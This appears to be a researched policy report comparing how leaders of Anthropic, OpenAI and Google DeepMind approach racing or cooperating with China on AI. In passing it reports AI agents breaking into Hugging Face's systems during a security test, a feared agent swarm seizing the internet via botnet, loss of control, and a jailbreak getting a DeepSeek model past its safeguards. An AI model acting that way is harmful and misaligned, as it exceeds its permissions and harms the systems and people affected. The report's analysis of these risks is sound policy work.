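# How the leaders of frontier AI companies differ on racing or cooperating with China

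## The companies, the rivalry with China and what is in dispute

The heads of the leading American AI companies agree that advanced AI could be dangerous and that it matters how China builds it, but they have disagreed about what to do. On 20 January 2026, two of them appeared together at the World Economic Forum in Davos. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, compared selling advanced computer chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea because Boeing profits from the casings. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called for "international cooperation", for instance on minimum safety standards that AI systems would have to meet before release. The transcript is in Digital Watch's *The Day After AGI* (2026).

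Amodei and Hassabis both said they would like AI to arrive more slowly, although Amodei sounded more hawkish. He wanted to withhold the chips from China to gain time, because he thought it would be very hard to get an enforceable agreement for both countries to slow down. Hassabis guessed on stage that Amodei would agree with him about the safety standards.

### The companies and the governments

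A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the limit of current capability. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is one. Amodei, a biologist by training, founded it with colleagues who had left OpenAI. OpenAI, whose chief executive is Sam Altman, makes ChatGPT and the GPT models behind it. Google DeepMind, Google's AI research division, makes the Gemini models.

These companies compete with one another as well as with China. Connor Martin, in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, describes Anthropic and OpenAI as being in a kind of prisoner's dilemma, in which neither wants to slow down alone because the other might take advantage. Martin, a former US Treasury official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, adds that both are preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations above a trillion dollars, which makes restraint expensive. The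 United States and China face the same dilemma, but no government has authority over both to enforce an agreement.

Four Chinese developers come up most often. DeepSeek drew worldwide attention in January 2025 with models that came close to American ones in some respects, at lower cost. Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud computing group, makes the Qwen models. Moonshot AI makes the Kimi models, and Zhipu, which now trades as Z.ai, makes the GLM models. In *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Kyle Chan (2026) told a US House committee in April that the best Chinese models trailed the American frontier by "several months or more". Chan says that DeepSeek and Alibaba both talk of building human-level AI, while Chinese policymakers care more about using AI in factories, hospitals and public services.

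Only the two governments can restrict trade in chips or sign an agreement, so the executives are largely arguing over what to ask of Washington. Neither government is simply racing or cooperating. President Donald Trump opposed global AI rules when he met President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026), though the two had agreed in September to open a channel for AI safety. Xi urges the two countries to coordinate to keep AI under human control, while his government runs what Chan calls a "Manhattan Project-like program" to free China from foreign chips.

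American chip policy has also changed. In January the moderator at Davos described the administration's approach as going as fast as possible while selling chips to China. By November the administration was tightening the limits, and The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* attributed the change to divisions within the administration.

### Terms that recur in the argument

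Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work. The leaders use different standards for it. Amodei's standard is a model that matches Nobel laureates in many fields at once, and at Davos he roughly stood by his forecast that one would exist by 2026 or 2027. Hassabis requires a system with all the cognitive capabilities of a human being, including robotics, and gave a 50% chance of reaching it by the end of the decade. These differences explain some of the difference in their urgency, because a person who expects AGI within two years expects to have less time to negotiate.

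Compute means the chips and computing capacity that developers use to train AI models and to run them each time they answer. In its policy paper *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028*, Anthropic argues that democracies must lead in AI and calls compute "the most important ingredient" of frontier models. Chips have to be physically moved across a border, so a government can withhold them in a way that it can't withhold a published idea.

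The Biden administration's export controls of October 2022 and 2023 restricted the sale to China of advanced AI chips and the advanced tools for making them, since a country with the tools could in time produce the chips itself. Chinese companies could still rent time on chips in other countries. To limit this, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers on 16 November 2026, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

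Developers can gain ground through distillation as well as through chips. They collect a stronger model's outputs in bulk and train a weaker model on them, which can copy capability cheaply and sometimes violates the owner's terms. Chan reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all documented large distillation campaigns that spread requests over networks of accounts to hide their origin. Anthropic attributes some of these campaigns to Chinese labs, including DeepSeek. Chan doesn't think distillation fully explains Chinese progress, because it improves a model only up to a point and Chinese labs have published innovations of their own.

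An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters the developer has published, so anyone can download, run or alter it. Many of the leading Chinese models are open-weight, and most of the leading American ones are not. This matters for any agreement because a developer can't recall a model once others have downloaded it.

Recursive self-improvement is AI doing the research that produces more capable AI, which then does the research for the next generation. Amodei says the process has begun across the industry. OpenAI says the fully autonomous form is not happening today, though its agents complete some research tasks that would take a skilled person several days, as Business Standard reported in September 2026.

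The moderator at Davos pointed out that this matters for China because whoever closes the loop first might gain a permanent lead, whereas if the loop doesn't close, followers can keep catching up as they do with ordinary technologies. Hassabis replied that AI would not be a normal technology, but that nobody yet knows whether the loop will fully close. The prospect of it closing supports opposite conclusions, because it raises both the value of a lead and the danger of a loss of control, meaning AI systems that act against their developers' intentions and that nobody can reliably stop.

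### Three questions inside "race or cooperate"

The phrase "race or cooperate" sounds like one choice. It covers at least three.

- Should the United States and its allies try to stay ahead of China? This is about relative position: how many months pass between an American model reaching some level of capability and a Chinese model reaching it.
- Should developers slow down? This is about speed. The current proposal is pacing, which means holding back the growth of frontier capabilities so that safety work can keep up, without stopping development.
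- Should Washington seek an agreement with Beijing? This is about commitments: what each government would promise, and what it would accept in return.

A person's answer to one of these questions doesn't determine their answers to the others. Someone who distrusts any treaty with China may still want American companies to agree among themselves to slow down. People who want a treaty may disagree about whether export controls are the best way to get one or the policy most likely to prevent it.

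A person can also say yes to all three, as Amodei does. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published at the end of November, Amodei (2026) writes that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", that developers need to slow down enough to get through the current period safely, and that the United States should pursue coordination with China on AI safety while "holding the line on export controls".

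Slowing down while staying well ahead of China may be hard in practice, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose that American models are eight months ahead, and that American developers work at half speed for a year while Chinese developers carry on as before. The Americans make six months' worth of progress while the Chinese make twelve, so the lead falls to two months. The United States therefore needs a large initial lead, some means of slowing China, or China's agreement to slow down too. Amodei wants all three if he can get them. In his September essay, quoted in TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development*, he asks democracies to hold the widest lead they can, to give them "the breathing room we need in order to pace effectively".

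In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, is less sure that a company can race and also urge restraint. He says that by racing towards superintelligence to set an example on safety, Anthropic induces others to race too. Amodei concedes that being ahead accelerates the field but thinks the good example is worth it. Mowshowitz thinks the example falls well short of what safety needs.

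### How the positions moved

- 2023: The Biden administration extended its chip controls. An open letter called for a pause in training the largest models, an idea that Amodei later said "made little sense" at the time because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about safety.
- 2024: The United States and China held official talks on AI and declared that humans should keep control of nuclear weapons. They had held no more by September 2026, according to *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI* (2026).
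- January 2025: After DeepSeek's success, Amodei, in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, argued that chip controls had become more important.
- May and June 2026: Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to restart the talks. Amodei was still presenting cooperation mainly as an alliance of democracies, on the reading in The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*.
- July 2026: OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security test. Hassabis proposed an industry standards body that would test frontier models before release. Employees of several labs signed a letter, quoted by Reece (2026), on keeping open "the option to buy time".
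- 12 September 2026: Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for a slowdown. Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk, the founder of the rival lab xAI, backed him within a day or so.
- Late September and early October 2026: Trump and Xi agreed on the safety channel and on a continuing dialogue, with the next exchange due by November, as Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, reported. Within days Trump was rejecting calls to work with China on AI safety, and he announced a voluntary accord with six American technology companies instead.
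- November 2026: In Shenzhen, Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, gave this account and said that limits on advanced chip sales would stay, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).
- 3 December 2026: US officials and the accord's signatories set deadlines. The companies are to hire external auditors by the end of December and to have minimum internal controls in place by the end of January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

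### What the leaders still disagree about

The September statements narrowed the dispute. None of the three leaders now argues for building as fast as possible regardless of safety, and none rules out dealing with China. They still disagree about what should come first and on what terms.

Amodei set out three steps: independent evaluators inside each company, then coordination among companies in democratic countries, then coordination with authoritarian governments. He said they need not come strictly in that order. His conditions, listed in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, were restrictions on chips and chipmaking equipment, better protection against the theft of models, and measures against unauthorised distillation.

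Altman sounded far more hopeful about a direct bargain. On the day Amodei's essay appeared, he told *Fortune* that Trump and Xi should strike a deal on AI and that it would be "like a one-page document". Hassabis saw a route in the essay to his own standards body, which could eventually coordinate a slowdown if the risks became severe.

The agreement also dealt less with China than the headlines suggested. In his post endorsing Amodei, reproduced in Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’* (2026), Altman accepted pacing and the evaluators but did not mention chips.

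Which order makes sense depends on four questions. The first is how far behind China is and how much of its progress comes from copying. If Chinese developers mostly follow American ones, an American slowdown would slow them too, and the calculation above is too pessimistic. The second is what China wants. A government that is not racing to AGI might accept limits on it without giving up much, while one that is racing secretly might sign an agreement and carry on. The third is how a larger American lead would affect bargaining. Beijing might settle, or it might conclude that any deal would keep it in second place. The fourth is what each side could verify. Amodei said at Davos that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get, and Altman's single page would need some means of verification.

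## Anthropic's case for leading first and negotiating from strength

Amodei wants an agreement with China in the end, but he wants the United States to be well ahead before it bargains. He has set out his reasons over several essays, and his company has added policy papers of its own. Put in order, the argument goes like this:

1. AI that outperforms the best human experts at most intellectual work may be only a year or two away.
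2. It would let an authoritarian government repress people without relying on other people to carry out the orders, and it would give its owner a large military advantage.
3. The Chinese Communist Party is the authoritarian government most able to build such AI and use it in these ways.
4. Compute decides who builds the best models.
5. The United States and its allies make the best chips, so they can secure a lead by withholding them from China and by stopping Chinese labs from copying American models.
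6. A lead gives democracies time to make AI safe, and gives them leverage over the terms of a deal.

The part of Anthropic's case about chips is the oldest, and the part about a deal came last. In July 2023, Amodei told a Senate subcommittee that the United States should secure its AI supply chain, from chipmaking equipment to the models on companies' servers.

### Why a Chinese lead would matter

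Amodei describes the AI he has in mind as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, Amodei (2026) asked readers to imagine 50 million people, all far more capable than any Nobel laureate, who think ten times as fast as anyone else. He thought such AI might be one or two years off, though it could take considerably longer.

His first worry is repression. A dictator today needs police officers, soldiers and censors, and AI could remove the limits on what those people are willing to do by replacing them. It could read most of a country's communications and list everyone who disagrees with the government, and a drone army could follow the people on the list.

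Amodei's second worry is war. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he says that a country three years behind in AI could be like an army of medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. He imagines a government assigning ten million of its geniuses to military strategy, ten million to making drones, ten million to weapons research and so on. The comparison rests on an intuition about how readily intelligence turns into force, and he offers no calculation to support it.

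Amodei answers two objections in the January essay. The first is that nuclear weapons would deter an attack however clever the attacker's AI was. He isn't sure they would, because AI might find ways to track missile submarines or to attack the satellites that warn of a launch. The second is that countries can defend themselves with their own drones and cyberdefences. He agrees, but thinks they would need comparably powerful AI. The outcome would therefore depend on who has the better AI, and he fears that recursive self-improvement will produce a runaway lead.

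He singles out the Chinese Communist Party because China is second only to the United States in AI and its government already runs a high-tech surveillance state, which it has used against the Uyghurs. He says democracies and AI companies, including his own, might also abuse the technology, and he wants a firm line against mass surveillance and propaganda at home. His claim is therefore that the Party poses a greater risk than the others do. People who trust Washington with powerful AI only slightly more than they trust Beijing will see much less value in the third step than he does, and they may prefer that neither government gets far ahead.

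In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, a post on his blog thezvi, Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei about export controls but thinks Amodei's "aggressively adversarial framing" makes good outcomes less likely.

### Why Amodei thinks chips will settle it

In January 2025 Amodei and Matt Pottinger, deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, argued in the *Wall Street Journal* for stronger chip controls. They wrote that Huawei's Ascend chips, the best China had, were substantially less capable than Nvidia's, and that Huawei seemed to be struggling to make enough of them even for customers at home.

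Within weeks DeepSeek's success seemed to undermine the case. The company said it had trained its model for about $6 million, and if good models were getting that cheap, chips might no longer matter much. Amodei told Jordan Schneider, who hosts the ChinaTalk newsletter and podcast, that he wrote his essay on the subject because people new to it were getting a lot wrong.

Amodei's reply in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* rests partly on a cost estimate. He guessed that the cost of training a model of any given ability was falling about fourfold a year. He also judged DeepSeek's V3 to be worse than the leading American models by a margin equivalent to about a twofold difference in cost. Together, these estimates implied that a model like V3 should cost about an eighth as much as American models from a year earlier. One of those, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had cost a few tens of millions of dollars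 to train. The $6 million figure for V3 was therefore roughly in line with the trend, but this time a Chinese company was the first to achieve the expected saving.

Developers put the savings into smarter models, so total spending keeps rising. Amodei expected that building AI smarter than almost everyone at almost everything would take millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars, and would most likely happen in 2026 or 2027. He argued that smugglers can hide a billion dollars' worth of trade but will find it hard to hide a hundred billion.

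He therefore thought the outcome depended on whether China got millions of chips. If it did, both countries would have powerful AI, and China might then pull ahead because it could put more talent and money into military uses and had a large industrial base. If it didn't, only the United States and its allies would have powerful AI, and they might turn a temporary lead into a lasting one. He wanted the second outcome, though he said the aim was to keep China from military dominance and that it should still share in the benefits for medicine and science. He didn't discuss an agreement with Beijing.

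Nearly two years later, neither world has fully arrived. Amodei now says that American labs are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Anthropic attributes the narrow gap to smuggled chips, chips rented in other countries, and distillation. That may be right, but it makes the argument about chips hard to test, because Anthropic could take a wide gap as evidence that the controls work and a narrow gap as evidence that they leak. A better test would be to close a leak and see whether the gap grows, and Washington's November restriction on remote access to chips may provide one.

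### Two versions of 2028

Anthropic makes its fullest case for leading in *2028* (2026), a policy paper published that May. The paper describes two versions of 2028, which differ mostly because of what Washington does in 2026.

In Anthropic's good scenario, the US government has closed the gaps in its export controls, and American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, with the lead still growing. When an American lab makes a leap, China has nothing similar until 2029 or 2030, and American network defenders use that time to fix weaknesses. American AI runs much of the world economy, Chinese firms sell to a small group of autocracies, and other countries want to join the winning side. Anthropic thinks the United States would then have significant leverage to get Beijing to cooperate on AI and trade.

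In the bad scenario, the gaps stay open and Chinese models are only a few months behind. China makes up for its slightly weaker models by deploying them faster in its industry and armed forces. Its hackers have got further into other countries' infrastructure, and Huawei and Alibaba sell cheap, adequate systems across poorer countries.

The paper's bad scenario looks much like the present. When Anthropic published the paper, it estimated that the American lead was "at least several months". The scenario describes what happens if nobody acts, and Anthropic wants policymakers to see inaction as a choice.

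It makes three requests. The first is to tighten the rules on smuggled chips, foreign data centres and chipmaking equipment, and to give enforcers more money. The second is to restrict Chinese access to American models and deter distillation, for instance with a law clarifying that large covert campaigns are illegal. The third is to promote exports of American AI, so that other countries don't build on Chinese systems.

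Anthropic also claims that a close race makes AI less safe, because companies with a rival just behind them will release models sooner and test them less, and governments will hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. The company points to poor safety practice in China, where only 3 of 13 leading labs had published any results of safety evaluations as of 2025. When American government testers used a common jailbreak (a technique for getting round a model's safeguards), one DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models.

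These figures suggest that Chinese labs take fewer precautions, but they don't show that the close race is the reason, or that American labs would be more careful with a bigger lead. The American labs are also within a few months of each other, as Amodei himself says, so much of the commercial pressure on them would remain even if they had a comfortable lead over China.

### Spending the lead

In September, Amodei addressed the pressure between American companies. He wanted to slow down for two reasons. One was the start of recursive self-improvement, which Anthropic had described from its own experience in June in *When AI builds itself*. The other was the break-in at Hugging Face by a swarm of agents. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei says that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm might be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked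 computers. He thought an extra year or two of work on alignment, meaning getting models to do what their developers intend, could greatly reduce the danger.

In the first of Amodei's three steps, each company would give outside evaluators nearly the same access as an employee. They would have desks, badges and laptops, and would examine how the company trains its models as well as the finished product. Amodei calls this the key step for checking any promise to slow down, and Anthropic committed to it at once. He cites the supervisors who work inside banks as a precedent. In The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?*, public policy commentator Aditya Sinha argues that the comparison doesn't work because bank examiners work for the supervisor, whereas an AI company would invite and contract its own evaluators and keep a narrow power to redact what they write.

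In the second step, companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress. Competitors who agree to hold back their products may be breaking antitrust law, so the companies would need a government waiver. In the third step, democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

How far the first two steps can go depends on the size of democracies' lead over China. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) describes Amodei as thinking that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead, because Chinese projects would overtake them if they slowed any further. A lead of six to twelve months would allow at most the low end of the extra year or two that Amodei would like. The 12 to 24 months in the May paper would match it almost exactly. Anthropic's hawkish and cautious papers are therefore more consistent than they first seem, since the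 company hopes chip controls will provide the lead needed for a slowdown.

### Four rungs of an agreement with China

Amodei doesn't think of an agreement as all or nothing. He sketches four levels, which ask progressively more of both governments:

1. A ban on a few plainly dangerous uses, such as helping someone to make biological weapons.
2. Compulsory testing of powerful models before release, for risks to do with cyberattacks, biology and alignment.
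3. A "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement that both countries accept.
4. A full pause, which he thinks unlikely because it would be so hard to verify.

The first rung is the easiest because neither government gains much from letting a terrorist make a pathogen. The second is harder, since each government would have to trust the other's tests or let someone else run them. The third would require each side to slow down just when speed might bring a permanent advantage. Amodei models it on SALT, the Cold War talks in which the United States and the Soviet Union capped their missiles. Sinha replies that satellites can count missiles, but a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where it is answering users' questions. He also notes that Amodei concedes that companies might game limits on inputs such as computing power.

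Timing is a bigger problem for Amodei's argument. The Indian Express reports that he wants to widen the American lead over the next three to five years, which would create more room for both sides to negotiate limits later. He also thinks that powerful AI may be a year or two away and that a dangerous swarm could be possible within months. If he is right, an agreement that waits for the lead to grow could come too late to prevent the danger. More modest agreements don't seem to need the wait, because a ban on help with biological weapons is worth having at any size of lead. Delay would do more harm to a limit on the speed of AI development, which is also the agreement for which he would most want leverage.

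### What the November essay keeps and changes

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei keeps all three steps and still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He welcomes the incident hotline the White House has set up with China. He also wants Congress to pass three chip-control bills: MATCH, AI OVERWATCH and Chip Security.

The main change is that Amodei now wants US law to limit the speed of AI development before China has any such limit. Anthropic has barred each new model that advances the frontier from working on its successors for 14 days, except for safety research. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend. According to Mowshowitz's summary of the essay on his blog, thezvi, Amodei answers the worry about China by saying that America has other ways to slow China down, must weigh the worry against safety, and has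 a large enough advantage to take reasonable precautions.

The United States could probably keep its lead under the law for a while, but not indefinitely unless something also slows China. Suppose, pessimistically, that each waiting period delays American developers by the full 60 to 90 days while Chinese developers don't wait at all. A lead of six to twelve months would then last for between two and six new models. The actual delay should be shorter, because people and older models could continue the research during the wait.

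Anthropic has delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. It has also held back general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse. Amodei calls the six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race, according to Freedom Bunker. But the delay does little to reduce the American lead, because the other American labs are still working. Google, for example, has released four Gemini 4 models since the middle of October.

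Mowshowitz thinks Amodei leaves open the important question of whether he would want an indefinite pause if everyone joined it, including China. Mowshowitz suspects he wouldn't. If Amodei would want one, China is his real obstacle, and an agreement would be very valuable to him. If he wouldn't, because he thinks companies can build AI safely and the benefits are too great to put off, China matters less to his case than it appears to.

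### Slowing down and pulling ahead at once

Sinha's main objection is that Amodei's September essay asks the United States to slow down and widen its lead at the same time. He draws on a preprint from the Belgian university KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI. The researchers model a race between two players whose choices depend on the gap between them, how much the winner gains, how bad losing control would be, and how likely it is that the prize exists at all. In one outcome, called Subversion, the leader pauses and the laggard sprints to get past. Sinha thinks Amodei describes this situation. Amodei's solution is to cut off the laggard's chips, but in the model the laggard stops sprinting when it becomes more afraid of a catastrophe.

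The two goals are compatible because a lead depends on the difference between the two sides' speeds. In the earlier example, where American developers with an eight-month lead work at half speed for a year, the lead stays at eight months only if Chinese developers also slow to half speed. For the lead to grow to twelve months, Chinese developers would have to slow to a sixth of their former speed. That is a lot to expect from chip controls alone, unless much of China's progress comes from copying.

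Amodei could reply that whatever China fears, a country that is behind and lacks chips can't race, however much it wants to. This is fair as long as the chip controls hold. But a Chinese government afraid of losing control would hold back even if chips got through. Sinha counts three paragraphs on chips in the essay and one sentence on sharing incident data with Beijing, and the balance does seem wrong. Sharing news of an accident would give up little of the lead, and it might affect China's motives, which chip controls can't.

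### A lead in what?

Stefan Bauschard, who writes a newsletter on AI and education, agrees with Amodei that the United States can't simply stop while China continues. But he objects that Amodei never says what it means to lead. One country might have the best model at mathematics while the other has more AI in its factories, and either could lose its lead with the next release. Bauschard thinks the gap that matters is one that changes what one side can do to the other, for example by letting it mount cyberattacks that the other can't detect or recover from. He adds that better drones require minerals, factories and engineers as well as a better model.

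Anthropic's one good answer is about cyberattacks. In April 2026 the company gave selected partners access to Mythos Preview, a model that can find weaknesses in software and chain them together into an attack. With its help, Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs in a month than in all of 2025. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese lab had built such a model first, the Chinese Communist Party could have used it to get further into American infrastructure. A lead here means the time defenders have to repair their systems before attackers get the same tool. In principle, someone could estimate how many months those repairs would take for a browser or a power grid.

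The claim about drones is much less precise. In January 2025, Amodei did cite China's industrial base as a reason why parity in AI might end in Chinese dominance. But the claim doesn't specify how much better America's AI would have to be to make up for having fewer factories, and the comparison with medieval swordsmen doesn't clarify this.

The argument about repression fits this strategy worst. In Anthropic's good scenario for 2028, China gets the same capabilities one or two years later, which delays automated repression inside China but doesn't prevent it. Amodei partly concedes this in the January essay, saying that even under a balance of power each government could go on repressing its own people. An American lead would do more to limit the spread of such systems to other countries, and it might give Washington some influence over how Beijing uses them.

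Another of Bauschard's complaints seems less fair. He says Amodei fears AI will escape human control but, when the subject is China, assumes it will obey whichever government owns it. But Amodei covers both cases in the passage Bauschard quotes. He says that Chinese projects "will run the alignment risks that US companies are carefully preventing", and that if they get through those risks they could dominate democracies militarily. "Carefully preventing" is generous to the American companies, though, since Amodei says in the same essay that less severe incidents like the one at Hugging Face had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

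### Whether the position serves the company

Many people suspect that Anthropic's position is good for its business. In June, Anthropic called for AI labs to slow down or pause, days after it had filed confidentially to sell shares to the public. Both Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* and Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) note the timing. *We Must Pace the Frontier* met the same suspicion in September. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, mentions the view that it was a marketing ploy ahead of the share sale, though he prefers to take Amodei at his word.

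The suspicion is reasonable, because Anthropic could profit from its position in several ways. A company that warns of its product's enormous power is also advertising the product. Regulation could also keep out challengers. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video start-up, says that rules only rich labs can afford would let incumbents write the rules and shut out competitors. Sinha similarly argues that requiring certificates for certain capabilities would freeze the ranking of companies on the day the rule took effect.

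Anthropic would profit most directly from the China policy. Each of the three requests in the May paper would help it sell Claude. Chinese labs that undercut it on price would have fewer chips and find it harder to copy its models, and the American government would help promote its products abroad. Nvidia and other chip sellers bear most of the cost of the chip controls, and Anthropic doesn't sell chips.

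Anthropic's position has cost it some revenue. In September 2025 it stopped serving companies that are more than half owned by firms from China and other countries where it doesn't offer Claude, wherever those companies operate. An executive told the *Financial Times* that this would cost revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. The rule also benefited Anthropic by closing off a route to distillation. The training delay and the hold on releases look like a more serious kind of sacrifice, because rivals can use the time to take customers.

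Two further facts count against the simplest version of the charge. Amodei was asking for a secure chip supply chain in 2023, long before there was a share sale to promote. The Pentagon also blacklisted Anthropic in March 2026, and Sinha points out in The New Indian Express that a government doesn't usually treat a company that has captured it this way. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic sometimes does the right thing against its own interests and sometimes doesn't, and that in some cases it had little choice.

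Chip controls can be the right policy even if Anthropic profits from them, and outsiders can check much of the case for them without trusting the company. The profit motive matters more for claims that only Anthropic can check, such as how much Chinese labs have copied from Claude or how much the delays have improved safety. The embedded evaluators could in time confirm or correct what the company says about its safety work. Amodei suggested METR for the job, but David Sacks, an investor who has advised Trump on AI, objects that METR shares investors and staff with Anthropic.

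## OpenAI's case for outbuilding China, and its turn towards pacing

Altman shares Amodei's fear that an authoritarian government will build the AI that the rest of the world depends on. In 2024 and 2025, he mostly wanted to prevent this by outbuilding China, and had less faith in withholding chips. OpenAI argued during those years that America had to win, although it had promised in its 2018 Charter to stop competing with a safer project that came close to AGI first. By September 2026 Altman was calling for a slower pace and for a deal between Trump and Xi.

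### Two versions of AI

Altman made the case in the *Washington Post* in July 2024. He described a race between the United States' democratic vision of AI and the authoritarian vision of China and Russia, according to GZERO Media's *What Sam Altman wants from Washington*. He asked for better cybersecurity, investment in infrastructure and new international arrangements for AI. He wrote that those in the lead had a responsibility to choose the democratic path now (Fortune, 2024).

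OpenAI made this argument to the White House science office in March 2025, while the Trump administration was preparing its AI Action Plan. The company wanted American-led AI to prevail over "CCP-built autocratic, authoritarian AI", referring to the Chinese Communist Party. It asked for faster data centre construction, more government use of AI and looser copyright limits on training data, as Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* recounts.

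Two months later, Senator Ted Cruz asked Altman at a hearing how close China was to American capabilities. Altman said it was hard to tell, but that the lead was "not a huge amount of time". He wanted regulation that "does not slow us down" (Goldman, 2025, *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations that could ‘slow down’ U.S*). He said meeting demand for AI would take more chips, data, energy and supercomputers, and summed this up as "Infrastructure is destiny". The day before the hearing, OpenAI had announced a plan to extend Stargate, its giant data-centre project, to other countries.

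Altman doesn't spell out every step, but his argument seems to be that people and governments will build on whichever AI is good and available, and that its makers' values will spread with it. A country that wants its own AI to spread would therefore need enough data centres to serve the world, and rules that don't hold its companies up. Amodei measures the lead by how many months it will take a Chinese lab to match an American model, while Altman cared at least as much about whose systems people would use.

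The step about values is the weakest. An AI system isn't democratic just because an American company owns it. Beijing also has less control over a Chinese open-weight model on a server in Kenya than it could have over a service that runs in China, though the model may still censor some answers. Altman's contrast fits hosted services much better than downloaded models, and the leading Chinese labs mostly offer models that anyone can download.

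### Chips, open models and copying

In August 2025 Altman told reporters in San Francisco that he was worried about China and that export controls alone probably wouldn't solve the problem. He said Washington might restrict the wrong thing, or "maybe people build fabs [chip factories] or find workarounds", according to The Standard's *Altman warns US may be underestimating China's AI surge*. His point about workarounds is stronger than his point about factories, because the controls also cover the most advanced chipmaking machines.

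Altman also said that China could probably build inference capacity faster, according to Newsio's *OpenAI’s Altman warns the U.S. is underestimating China’s next-gen AI threat* (2025). Inference means running a trained model to answer its users, and a country needs a great deal of capacity for it to serve the world with its AI. If China can build that capacity faster, the United States can't count on winning by building and needs another advantage, most obviously better chips. So in 2025 Altman's strategy needed chip controls, or at least a lasting American advantage in chips, more than his remarks suggested.

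Altman's respect for Chinese developers grew. In February 2026 he told CNBC that the progress of Chinese technology companies was "remarkable" and that they were "near the frontier" in some areas, according to eWeek's *Sam Altman Calls China’s AI Rise ‘Remarkable’* (2026).

Altman acknowledged in August 2025 that competition from Chinese open-weight models such as DeepSeek's had influenced OpenAI's decision to publish an open-weight model. If the race is for adoption, the decision makes sense, because developers who would have built on a free Chinese model can now build on a free American one, but it is less useful for staying ahead, since Chinese labs can download the model too.

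In July 2026 the Trump administration considered banning Chinese open models after Moonshot released Kimi K3, which rivalled the best American models. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told journalists that "having more models is a good thing", and OpenAI signed an industry letter in favour of open weights. Amodei also opposed a ban, which he called protectionist and ineffective, but Anthropic didn't sign the letter. He was more concerned about chip exports, distillation and safety testing, and he doubted the letter's claim that wide access helps defenders more than attackers. Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, suspects that everyone involved had business reasons. She suggests that OpenAI may not have wanted the government to decide which models companies could offer.

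OpenAI is closer to Anthropic on distillation by Chinese developers, which both companies have complained about, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026). When OpenAI released its reasoning model o1-preview, it hid the model's written reasoning from users. Pachocki (2026) says in *An Alien Mind* that the main reason was to keep the reasoning useful for monitoring the model, and that preventing distillation was a secondary reason.

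OpenAI therefore objects to copying but not to Chinese models as such. That distinction is hard to apply, because someone who downloads a Chinese model can't tell how much of its ability came from copying.

### An international body with China in it

Altman proposed international oversight before he endorsed pacing. Digital Watch's *Keynote-Sam Altman* summarises a keynote in which he said the world might need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which sets safety standards for nuclear power and works to stop the spread of nuclear weapons.

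Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, made the idea more specific on 13 May 2026, hours before Trump's meeting with Xi in Beijing. He said OpenAI would support a US-led body that included China, which could start by linking the US Commerce Department's AI testing centre with other countries' safety institutes. Lehane thought the United States could use its lead in AI to set this up. This is close to Amodei's view that a lead gives leverage, but Amodei wants to widen the lead, whereas Lehane would have used the one America had in May.

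Altman took the idea to a lunch with heads of government at the G7 summit in June, according to Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models* (2026). On 1 July he set it out in the *Financial Times*. His forum would agree safety standards, have independent experts assess AI's capabilities and dangers, and offer the technology to countries and companies that followed the rules. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) quotes him as saying it could also protect against commercial pressures "that can lead to unsafe racing".

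Altman asks less of authoritarian governments than Amodei did in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. According to Transformer, Amodei wanted allied democracies to build quickly, keep key chips from their rivals, and offer a share of AI's benefits to authoritarian countries that became liberal democracies. Altman's plan would require governments to follow the safety rules but not to become democracies, which Beijing is much more likely to accept.

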